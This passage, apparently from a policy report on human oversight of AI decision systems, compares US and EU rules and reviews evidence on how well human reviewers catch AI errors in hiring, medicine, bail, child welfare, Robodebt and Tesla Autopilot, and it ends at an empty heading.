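The original Missouri bill covers at least four of the five and leaves courts to work out that a satnav needs less supervision than a dose checker. It also makes the driver an owner, because the driver operates the satnav. There is some sense in this, since a driver who follows the satnav into a river should have been looking at the road. But negligence law has always required that, so the bill would have added little.

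The committee substitute is a modest improvement. Its definition of AI covers only autonomous systems that influence real decisions. This probably excludes the spell-checker, although one built on a large language model could be harder to classify. The definition still covers the chatbot, but the shop's oversight would only have to be proportionate to the risk, perhaps a monthly review of a sample of refusals.

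Colorado's act covers only the CV ranker. That scope is easy to defend if the act's purpose is to protect people's access to jobs, housing and similar opportunities. Medical regulators and malpractice law still cover the dose checker, so leaving it out is less serious than it looks, but those rules don't necessarily give a patient a right to have a human review the decision.

The EU oddly treats a dose checker that learned its limit from data differently from one whose limit a pharmacist typed in. If the limit is wrong and a patient receives ten times the right dose, the danger is the same either way. People can inspect a typed rule more easily than a learned one, which is a reason for the distinction, but it has little to do with the need for somebody to notice the mistake.

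A legislature could combine tests by requiring training, records and risk assessments only for a list of uses and relying on a general duty of care for everything else. The landlord would have no paperwork for the email filter but could still be liable for ignoring a known fault in it. This would keep most of the flexibility that supporters of the Missouri bill wanted, and companies would know in advance which systems needed records.

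### When adding a person takes the system out of scope

An employer can avoid California's privacy regulations by giving a person a real part in the decision. If that person meets the regulations' conditions for human involvement, the regulations have improved the decision without being enforced. But the employer might instead add someone who just clicks through the files and call that involvement.

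The temptation depends heavily on the number of decisions. Suppose complying with the regulations costs an employer $60,000 a year, a proper review takes five minutes, a token review takes twenty seconds, and recruiters cost $40 an hour.

| Applications a year | Comply with the regulations | Review every file properly | Click through every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60,000 | about $3,300 | about $200 |
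| 100,000 | $60,000 | about $333,000 | about $22,000 |

A small employer would save most of the money by reviewing every file properly, so it might as well do that. For the large employer, proper review is the most expensive choice, and complying with the regulations would be better. But if it thinks nobody will notice that its reviewers are only clicking through the files, it can save another $38,000 a year. These figures are invented, and compliance costs would also rise somewhat with the number of applications, but the incentive to pretend to review is probably strongest where the software affects the most people.

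(Some employers never face this choice, because California's regulations don't cover them at all. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a business below the revenue threshold is still covered if it processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act also covers nonprofits.)

Colorado presumes that an employer is covered by its act unless the employer shows that its reviewer did real work, which weakens the incentive to add a reviewer in name only. The European Commission's draft guidelines remove that incentive by disregarding human involvement when determining coverage, but a provider then gets no benefit from designing a product that leaves the real decision to people.

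### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried letting employers judge whether a law covers them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary and to notify candidates. These are not oversight duties, but the law's scope depends on the human's role in the decision, much as California's does.

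The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment. A tool whose score counts for 40% of the decision is covered if two interviews count for 30% each, but not if a single interview counts for 60%. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many recruiters couldn't state them.

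*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested how employers responded. Its 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply because a recruiter was involved. The students may also have missed a few documents, although documents that are so hard to find aren't much use to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean a violation or a lawful decision that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

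Nearly all the reports that employers did publish showed impact ratios above 0.8, which a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases treats as acceptable. (The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often.) The software may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have reconsidered whether the law covered it, changed how it used the tool, and published nothing.

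The city also struggled to tell the difference. The Office of the New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city department in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The cases are only potential because proving a violation would require knowing how each company used its software. Still, the gap suggests that the department had accepted many companies' silence as evidence that they had nothing to disclose.

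The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in about two years. Applicants had little reason to complain if nobody had told them that software was involved. Even those who tried to complain might have failed, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place.

The city could have improved the law with a small change, by requiring every employer that uses software to score or rank candidates to publish either an audit or a short explanation of why the law didn't apply. Employers could still have given a bad explanation, but a missing document would have been a violation that any applicant could see.

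## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human review removes some mistakes and adds others. The result depends on how often the system errs (e), what share of its errors the reviewers correct (d) and what share of its correct outputs they wrongly override (f). After review, the error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is their false overrides.

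Suppose the insurer's claims software is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers correct 40% of the errors but override 2% of the correct recommendations. In 10,000 claims, the software makes 500 errors, of which the reviewers correct 200 and miss 300. They also override 190 of the 9,500 correct recommendations, so 490 claims are still decided wrongly. Reviewing all 10,000 claims therefore lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

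If the vendor improves the software until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewers raise the error rate to about 2.6%. They are no worse than before, but they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly change.

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

At an error rate of 5%, d has to be more than 19 times f, and at 1%, more than 99 times f.

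| System's error rate | After review, if d = 40% and f = 2% | After review, if d = 80% and f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the weaker reviewers check it, review would still reduce total harm if a missed error did more than about five times as much damage as a false override. Wrong denials can easily be that much worse than wrong approvals, which supports California's stricter rule for denials.

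Disagreeing with the system isn't enough to count towards d. A doctor who replaces the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one has overridden the system, but the patient is no better off.

### What the experiments can test

Researchers have measured d and f, or something close to them, in many experiments. The experiments and trials below test what people do when they see a recommendation that may be wrong. None of them tests a legal duty, which would require comparing similar employers with and without the duty, including those that ignore it or comply only on paper.

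The experiments are also better evidence about routine approval than about review after a complaint, because their participants look at a recommendation that nobody has challenged, as a human in the loop does. The reviewer of the warehouse applicant's complaint in Denver would have had a letter explaining what was wrong and four years of payslips.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The experiment closest to European law comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues cite the oversight rules in the GDPR and the AI Act as their reason for running the experiment, but they did not place any participant under a legal duty.

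In a 2023 experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the plus or minus marks each applicant received for gender.

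The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without AI somewhat favoured women, but those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men and became less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the AI, but their overrides did little to counter its discrimination. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had.

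Frequent disagreement with an AI system is poor evidence of good oversight, because reviewers who override right and wrong recommendations equally often reduce errors only when the system is wrong more than half the time.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the task was artificial. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, without a CV or interview, and did not answer to a manager or regulator. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An employer or regulator could provide that guidance.

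*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment, found much closer agreement with the AI. In it, 528 online participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, with four minutes in each round to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable.

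Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, about 90% of participants' selections favoured that group. When the AI's bias was more moderate and modelled on real language models, the rate at which participants favoured a group did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were swayed by some of them.

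The reviewers were members of the public, not recruiters, and many had little experience of hiring. They had no good reason to reject an individual recommendation, because the candidates were equally qualified. If an AI always prefers the White candidate among equals, no single file contains an obvious mistake, and the discrimination appears only when somebody counts the results. Better reviewers would not solve this problem, because an employer would need to compare selection rates across many applicants, which is closer to New York City's bias audit than to human review.

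### Doctors given wrong advice

The cases in medical trials usually have a correct answer, so these trials measure the reviewer's ability more directly. In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, they had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given wrong advice on three of six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect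 on those who read the errors may have been larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone. Errors in half the recommendations are also far more than a hospital would tolerate. Errors that frequent might make doctors suspicious, and rarer ones could be harder to catch.

Radiologists did worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

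| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Putting these figures into the formula, with an error rate of 30% as in the last 40 scans, gives a final error rate of about 38% for the inexperienced radiologists, 36% for the middle group and 29% for the very experienced. Only the most experienced would have improved on the suggestions, and only just. (This overstates the harm to patients, because choosing a neighbouring category on the scale may not change anyone's treatment.)

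Expertise seemed to offer more protection in a study of skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Wrong AI suggestions made the public much less accurate at telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Wrong suggestions hardly affected the doctors, who had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph.

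Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. But without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. With AI, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in roughly four cases out of five. Many doctors evidently rejected correct suggestions or ranked them below their own. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students deferred to the AI more often than the doctors did.

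Reviewers probably also catch more errors when the answer is easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. These trials may therefore underestimate how often reviewers catch simple factual errors, such as misread dates on a CV.

### When people and AI work well together

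Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice show how people fail, but not whether people do better overall with AI. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. When people alone were better than AI alone, the combination beat both. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the combination's average shortfall against the better of the two also disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

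Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis.

This casts doubt on the idea that adding a person always improves a good system. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Many of the studies tested people using AI to do a task rather than checking its finished decisions. The main comparison is also with the better performer in each experiment, which was sometimes the human. The researchers themselves audited only small samples of the AI agents' work.

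The right comparison for judging an oversight law depends on what a hospital would do otherwise. If it would rely on doctors alone, the gain of 0.53 is the relevant figure, and letting doctors use AI looks worthwhile. If it would let the AI decide by itself, an oversight duty has to lead to better decisions than the AI makes alone, which is harder.

Trials of doctors using AI have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, found that access to a language model brought no significant improvement over conventional resources. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same kind of cases to test a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and pointed out disagreements.

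The 70 doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82% when they saw it after giving their own. In the last group, the AI helped improve final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and neither score differed significantly from the doctors' scores with AI. Working with the AI clearly helped the doctors, but the trial gives no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

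The largest favourable result comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

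This is strong evidence for the workflow as a whole. The software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In interim results, the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The trial didn't count how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected, so it doesn't provide d or f. The improvement could have come from the software pointing out tumours that people had missed, from radiologists dismissing its false alarms, or from both. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so nobody can tell how much the radiologists added.

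The result is still relevant to anyone drafting an oversight duty. Under a law that required two people to read every scan, radiologists would have found fewer cancers and spent more time than under the Swedish arrangement, even though such a law would sound safer.

Nearly all the other medical results come from simulations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, where the doctor isn't also talking to a patient. A doctor with a full waiting room may check less carefully than a doctor volunteering in a study, but may also check more carefully because a mistake could hurt a real person.

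### Explanations

Many oversight rules are based on the assumption that reviewers will catch more errors if they can see why a system reached its result. In the dermatology study, some members of the public saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Change in the public's accuracy | Answer only | With a language model's explanation |
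|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation made people more accurate overall because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases, but it made them worse at spotting the AI's two errors. A company could truthfully report that explanations improved its results even though its reviewers caught fewer errors.

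The format of an AI's answer also affects how often reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time if they saw it with little or no explanation, and about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they repeated the wrong first choice 63–80% of the time.

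Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping doctors find and correct errors. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it was not significant when the analysis was limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, though this also excluded many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

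It is unclear whether explanations help reviewers catch AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but this was an exploratory result about overall performance. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine described an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Requiring explanations may benefit the people affected by a decision, but legislatures shouldn't assume that it will help reviewers catch more errors.

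### An independent judgment first, and forced delay

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it. Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose each image before seeing the AI's suggestion and others see the suggestion first. Seeing the suggestion first tended to make people defer to the AI more. Among doctors, the share who deferred completely rose most, by 19 percentage points, when a language model provided an explanation. Yet once everyone had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

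Everett and colleagues also found no significant overall difference, although their trial was too small to detect a modest one. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The transcripts suggest this may be partly because the AI was influenced by the doctor's answer when the doctor went first. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

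An employer that wants two independent opinions should therefore make sure that neither the reviewer nor the AI has access to the other's answer before giving its own. Having the reviewer decide first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to work through every file. The insurer's fastest quotas would not allow enough time for this.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people less reliant on an AI's suggestions. Its 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to decide first, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The study is weak support for a legal minimum delay of, say, thirty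 seconds per file, because a busy reviewer might well spend that time looking at something else.

### Training, seeded errors and accountability

All the doctors in the trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They still did substantially worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

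Training against prejudice also has uncertain benefits. In the CV experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

Training people with a system that sometimes fails is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those whose training included a few wrong diagnoses later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The experiment was small, and unlike real overseers, the participants didn't do the job for months.

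Airport security uses the same idea during daily work. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. An insurer could similarly put 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong into a month's files, as long as it removed them before they affected a patient. If reviewers caught 20, the insurer would estimate d, the share of errors they catch, at 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. It would also need to estimate f, the share of correct recommendations they override, because reviewers who expect planted errors may override too much. For that, it would need recommendations known to be correct.

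Making reviewers answer for the result can also help. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some of the best support for the theory behind oversight duties, because a duty can create such accountability. But for this to work, reviewers would have to answer for following the software as well as for overriding it.

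The most recent remedy uses other AI models to check the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the judgments of three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

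The trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the traffic light. The light probably accounted for much of the effect, since it showed doctors which cases to check. That would suit an insurer with thousands of files, because reviewers could spend twelve minutes on each red one and much less on the rest. But it also makes reviewers dependent on the other models. If those models make the same mistake as the first, the light will be green even though the answer is wrong.

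### Loss of skill

A reviewer who can catch errors today may lose that ability after years of accepting an AI's answers. The experiments above last about an hour, which is too short to detect such a loss. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

The most direct evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

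This is a worrying drop for experienced doctors over a few months, but the study was observational. The patients examined without AI may have been different after the change, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention without the highlighting, which would still mean missed growths for patients.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. A junior radiologist who has always seen the AI's answer first is in a similar position, although the students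 weren't professional reviewers.

An oversight duty assumes that someone can do the work, or at least judge it, without the system. A hospital could have its doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, but if the AI helps them find more growths, they would miss some growths in the patients they examine without it.

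## What happened where people supervised AI in practice

Experiments on human reviewers usually last about an hour and test them on cases with known answers. Courts, welfare agencies and companies have supervised automated systems for years, but researchers studying them seldom know which outputs were wrong. Most field studies therefore measure how decisions changed and what happened to people afterwards.

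### Judges with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a score that predicted whether a person convicted of a nonviolent felony would reoffend. The state wanted judges to keep low-scoring defendants out of jail and prison, but judges were free to ignore the score.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the change. The score influenced judges. Defendants who just qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Overall incarceration didn't change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

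Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in the 2024 version of their paper that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether these judges supervised the tool well depends partly on whether young defendants deserve leniency, which no one can determine from a prediction of reoffending.

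The study found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. This was partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Kentucky's experience says more about the effect of a law. Its judges already received an algorithm's rating of each defendant's risk when they set bail. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider the rating and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to Albright's slides, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Just before the law, about 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges set no money bail in only 32% of them, as McKay (2025) explains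 in *Who decides?*

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction because the method of calculating risk stayed the same. After the law took effect, judges waived money bail about 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges had probably ignored the risk ratings until the law made them look. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in waivers to the recommendation itself for defendants near the cutoff.

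Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed another crime, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release. If so, this supports the worry that reviewers who must justify only their overrides will learn to follow the machine's recommendations.

The law had less effect on who left jail, presumably because many defendants had already been able to pay their bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67%, although full compliance would have meant releasing all of them. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Judges who ignored the scores faced no penalty.

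In an earlier version of the study, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A state that checked each judge separately for bias could therefore find little, even though the racial gap had widened.

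Neither state's results show how many of the algorithm's errors the judges caught, because a judge who set money bail against the recommendation may have had information that the algorithm didn't use or may have disliked the policy.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

Researchers got a better measure from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, a tool has shown the county's child welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families, and the staff decide whether to send an investigator. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in care, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

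For a time, the system used some wrong data to calculate scores, often recording a zero where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw, in 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the other families they visited.

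Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families that had a mandatory label by mistake, which is modestly lower than the 66% for all families with the label. Some of these investigations of mislabeled families may have been justified anyway by what the caller said.

An "error" here means that the score differed from the one the tool would have produced with correct data. Even that score could have been wrong about the child. Most of the errors were small, and the study analyzed past events rather than a planned experiment.

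The conditions were also unusually favourable. Staff could look up the same family records in a separate system and see history the tool had missed. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The Polish colonoscopy study raises the same concern about lost skill.

Staff corrected individual cases but apparently didn't find the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing staff a summary of the data behind each score might have exposed it. But they also think staff might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

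*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 cases in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult the tool's score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

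The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from having to piece together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation. This is some of the best field evidence that professionals and an algorithm can work well together. However, as in the Swedish screening trial, the algorithm never decided alone. Here that was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills used simulations to compare the algorithm alone with social workers using the tool, and the results favoured the social workers.

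### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the earnings that people on benefits reported with their tax records. A compliance officer used to take part in every investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). The government removed staff from this process under a new scheme, later known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and calculated many debts automatically.

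It relied on income averaging, which divides a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the system assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then flags her as having underreported her income and owing money.

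The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The counts probably differ because some notices didn't end in a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government had already settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt based on income averaging.

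IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the key message of the commission's report to be that a human in the loop would have prevented what happened. The article also points out that Robodebt wasn't technically AI. The commission's recommendation on automated decisions calls for a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, but it does not call for an official to approve each decision.

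That emphasis seems right, because the mistake was in the rule. An official who only checked whether the computer had divided by 26 correctly would have approved every debt. Stopping the student's debt would have taken an official who could ask for her payslips and cancel the debt after reading them. But doing this for hundreds of thousands of people would have taken a lot of officials' time, and saving that time was presumably one of the attractions of automation.

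Many people noticed the problem with Robodebt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. A later Australian Government, led by a different party, acknowledged serious failings in the public service and in the checks that should have stopped the scheme much earlier. Robodebt is therefore also a case of oversight without power, because the people who understood the error couldn't make those in charge stop the scheme.

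A single scandal can't show how many wrong debts human officials would have prevented, because the scheme changed the data, the method and the staffing at the same time, and no comparable group of benefit recipients stayed on the old process. The evidence of harm is very strong, but it supports a right to challenge the rule at least as well as it supports requiring an official to approve every debt.

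### Drivers who supervise Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. The driver is a human on the loop who must watch the road and take over when necessary, with perhaps a second or two to act.

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into how well this arrangement worked. It examined roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. The findings show that telling drivers to pay attention was not enough, but because they come only from crashes, they can't show how often drivers successfully took over.

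Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. NHTSA noted that Tesla had accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added reminders and attention checks, including when drivers switched on automatic steering or used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the steering feature, Teslarati reported.

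NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the update by the end of 2025. That is a very high completion rate for a recall, but it only measures installation of the update, and drivers may still not be watching the road.

In April 2024, within months of Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA closed its investigation and immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. NHTSA also knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the fix, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When it tested the old and new software with the car's camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

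The test is more informative than the crash count because it directly measured whether one safeguard had improved under a particular condition, and apparently the safeguard hadn't. The 20 crashes don't show whether crashes became more or less common, because that would require the number of miles the updated cars drove on Autopilot, plus the crashes and mileage for the old software. If the updated cars had driven 500 million miles, 20 crashes would mean one every 25 million miles, but if they had driven 50 million, the rate would be ten times higher.

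Researchers could have made a better comparison if Tesla had sent the update to a random half of the cars a few weeks before the rest. They could then have compared the two halves for crashes and for how long drivers looked away from the road. Briefly delaying a safety fix is uncomfortable, but it might be justified if nobody knew whether the fix worked. A regulator could ask for this kind of staggered release whenever a manufacturer changes how a product keeps its human supervisor attentive.

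### Reviewers with twice as much to read

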